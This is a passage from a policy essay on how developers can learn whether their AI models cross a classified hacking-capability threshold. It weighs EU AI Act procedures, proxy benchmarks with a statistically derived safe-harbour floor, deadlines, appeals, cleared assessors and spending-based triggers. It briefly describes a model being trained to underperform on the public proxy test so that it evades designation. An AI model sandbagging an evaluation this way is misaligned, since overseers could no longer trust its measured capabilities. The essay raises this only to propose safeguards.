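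The developer can argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it doesn't pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It does this using the public criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, benchmark scores, autonomy, access to tools and number of business users.

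A developer that the Commission has designated in this way can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. These rules date from the Act's adoption in 2024. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI and would not change this procedure.

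This gives most developers far better notice than the American scheme does, because they can calculate before training starts whether their model will cross the threshold. A developer whose model is below 10^25 still can't be sure how the Commission will weigh the other criteria. The clear part of the rule also depends on compute, which predicts hacking ability poorly.

Two details are worth copying. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A firm that fine-tunes a model every two weeks can apply that rule without asking anyone. A third would be far too high a threshold for a hacking test, though, because a small amount of training can add a lot of skill. The right to argue against the presumption is also useful because it comes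 at the start of the process, when a correction can still affect the launch.

The six-month wait is not worth copying, because a leading developer may well have replaced its model by then.

### Telling developers where the line is

**A description in words.** The NSA could describe the threshold in a sentence like those in the nuclear rule, such as "can take over a company's network unaided", without revealing any flaws or techniques. Engineers without clearances would then know which ability officials care about and could plan for the rule. But a developer near the threshold would still be unsure whether its model met it. Nuclear operators avoid this problem because they get the secret numbers as well as the public text. A description therefore works best with private disclosure to the developers who need more detail.

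**A reference model.** Officials could instead announce that the threshold is roughly the hacking ability of a named model, run with named tools. Adversaries would learn little that they couldn't guess from the events of June. Small labs would need to be able to run the reference model, and they can't run Mythos Preview. An open model would be much easier to compare against, but the best open models trail the closed ones by about half a year, so they may fall below the threshold.

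Officials could set a public floor below the threshold and promise that no model under it will be covered, which lawyers call a safe harbour. A developer would check whether its model is under the floor by running an open proxy test, a public benchmark that measures roughly the same ability as the secret one.

The worse the proxy predicts the secret score, the further below the threshold the floor must be. CAISI's published results allow a rough estimate of the distance. Suppose ExploitBench is the proxy, the secret test resembles CTF-Archive, and the threshold is Mythos Preview's level. Across CAISI's four models, the CTF-Archive score exceeded the ExploitBench score by 8 points (Mythos Preview) to 30 points (GPT-5.5). The standard deviation of these gaps is about 9.7 points. When a developer compares its model with Mythos Preview, both models' gaps vary, so the uncertainty is √2 × 9.7,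 or about 14 points.

If officials accept a 5% chance that a model exactly on the floor would reach the threshold on the secret test, the floor has to be 1.645 × 14, or about 23 points, below Mythos Preview's 57%, which is roughly 35%. GLM-5.2, which scored 21%, would fall safely below the floor. The developers of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 38% and 41%, would have to ask. That is the right result for GPT-5.5 because it beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive.

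Four models are too few for a reliable figure, and the calculation assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. The NSA could calculate the floor more reliably from its own scores and publish only the result. Developers of most weaker models would then not need to ask about designation, and officials would not need to test those models. Developers near the frontier, who have the most at stake, would gain little.

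A developer could cheat by training its model to fail the public proxy test, which is the main weakness of this approach. Officials could ask the developer for a signed statement that it tried to get the best score it could, and spot-check a few models on the secret test. They would also have to replace the proxy when attackers find new uses for skills it doesn't measure.

The promise has to cover the Commerce Department as well as the NSA, since an export letter took Fable off the market in June. A promise from both would also give the developer of a designated model a better chance of getting into court, as the landowners did in *Hawkes*.

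### Deadlines, reasons and a second look

The procedural fixes reveal nothing about the tasks, so secrecy is little reason to reject them. They also need less negotiation. The order leaves the procedure to the agencies, so the NSA director could adopt most of them by memo.

A deadline for officials would keep their answer from arriving after the launch date. Fifteen days from delivery of a working model might be reasonable, since the chemical programme's 45 days would be too long for most launches. Deciding what happens if officials miss the deadline is harder. If the model then counts as uncovered, the agency has a strong reason to be punctual, but it may also rush the test or designate models it is unsure about to be safe. Theo Bearman warned in the comments collected by Rosen and O'Brien that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies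 allowed them. As a compromise, officials could be allowed to extend the deadline once, by ten days, if they give a written reason.

Written reasons would let a developer look for mistakes without going to court for an unclassified summary. One page could state the version tested, the date, the number of tasks and attempts, the tools, and whether the result was close to the cut-off. The Federal Reserve similarly proposed giving each bank more information about its own results. To protect the tasks, officials should report a range, such as "5 to 10 points above the cut-off", instead of an exact score. Written reasons don't help much if the problem is a faulty task, because the developer still can't see the task.

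**Retesting.** Officials could reduce the role of luck by retesting a model on new tasks and averaging the two scores. The bank reform shows how much averaging can help. 鲍 reported that the Federal Reserve expects its changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would have that effect if the yearly results vary independently. Two successive two-year averages share one result, so the change between them is half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. That is typically half the yearly change without averaging.

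The Federal Reserve uses averaging in some cases, but it will test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks each year and count only the larger loss. This protects the public when one shock misses a bank's weakness, but it makes a harsh result more likely. The NSA could follow both examples by averaging repeated runs of the same kind of attack, while designating a model that is clearly dangerous at any one kind. The retest would require new tasks, which are expensive to write and lose their value if they leak.

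**Appeal.** A developer could also appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Banks can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, and Goldman Sachs got its capital buffer reduced from 6.4% to 6.2% that way in 2024. But the same board makes both decisions. The chemical programme let a company contest an enforcement order before a neutral officer, which is a better model when the first decision-maker also wrote the test.

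An AI developer's appeal could go to a panel with one cleared member each from the Treasury, CISA and NIST. The panel could see the test tasks, so it could catch faulty ones that the developer can't. The president might have to amend the order first, since the order assigns the determination to the NSA director. Officials would also have to decide whether a disputed model can launch during the appeal. The panel could keep appeals short by hearing only claims of factual error, not arguments about where the threshold should be.

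### Cleared outside assessors

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, contains the most developed proposal for outside checks. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside who has the expertise to catch errors. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres for a government sponsor, and her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

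The assessors would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services after an independent assessment. The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

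The plan is compatible with every argument for secrecy, because only cleared people would see the tasks. It would be most useful for finding errors in the test. The chemical programme offers some evidence that such checks work. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the programme's secret risk model left out economic damage and treated every site as equally vulnerable. It was able to make these criticisms in public without publishing the model.

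These centres are independent of developers but not of the government. All of Liu's examples work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the benchmark is bad. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the centres report serious disagreements directly to the intelligence committees, or by paying for the assessments through another department.

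Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities exist. She is probably right about the facilities. Time is a bigger concern, since FedRAMP approvals have traditionally taken many months. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark once or twice a year, and by examining individual models only when the score is close to the threshold or the developer objects.

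The developer still wouldn't know the threshold. Liu's second proposal does more for openness, but it concerns the trusted partners. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a partner based on the functions an organisation performs. A hospital network or a software company like Legion could then see whether it qualifies and complain if officials rejected it but accepted a similar applicant.

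### Publication after the fact

Some secrets lose most of their value with time. The NSA could publish retired tasks once vendors have fixed the flaws, publish the designations of launched models, and report each year on its decisions and how long they took. Similarly, the nuclear regulator stages mock attacks on power plants at least every three years and must by law report the results to Congress each year, in both a classified and an unclassified version.

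Outside researchers could then check the quality of the test, and developers could run the old tasks on their own models to estimate roughly where the threshold had been. This would come too late for a model that officials had already designated wrongly.

A few retired tasks would have to stay secret, since an attack technique can remain useful after vendors have fixed the original flaw. The agency should also publish its checks of whether the test works, or at least a summary. Even the Federal Reserve wasn't publishing the results of its internal model checks when it proposed its reform, although it asked the public whether it should.

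### Regulating the developer instead of the model

All these designs use a model's score to decide whether the rules apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large AI companies, based on their yearly spending on research or computing power. They point out that the United States has long regulated banks and insurers this way because their products change too fast for rules about each one. In 2025, they estimated that only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

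A company could easily tell whether a rule based on spending applied to it, because it knows what it spends. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, for example, a lab that spent $700 million would know the rule didn't cover it and could predict when that would change, without a clearance, a proxy test or an answer from the NSA. Publishing the threshold would also reveal nothing about hacking tasks or American defences.

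Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules for companies can cover things that no model test measures, such as how a company protects research secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Such rules would also help with models that a company never releases. In the same set of comments with Rosen, Joe O'Brien noted that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before a public launch. A review triggered by a planned release could miss such a model completely.

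But spending is a poor guide to which model is dangerous. A large company's translation model would fall under the rules, while a ten-person security firm that had trained an open model to write exploits would not. Companies could also move research into partnerships or subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, so the law would have to count related companies' spending together. And Congress would have to pass legislation before a spending trigger could impose duties on anyone.

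The bank stress tests combine the two approaches. A public size threshold, $100 billion in assets, generally determines which banks are tested, and the test then determines how much capital each one needs. An AI version could use spending to decide which developers must submit their strongest models, and the classified score to decide what happens to each model. Large developers would then know they had to take part, but they would still need the deadline, the written reasons and the appeal, because the result would depend on a test they couldn't see.

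The small security firm would need a separate rule. Officials could apply the plain-language description to any company that trains a model specifically for hacking, regardless of how much it spends. Such a firm knows what it is building, so it could judge much more easily than the developer of a general-purpose chatbot whether the description fits.
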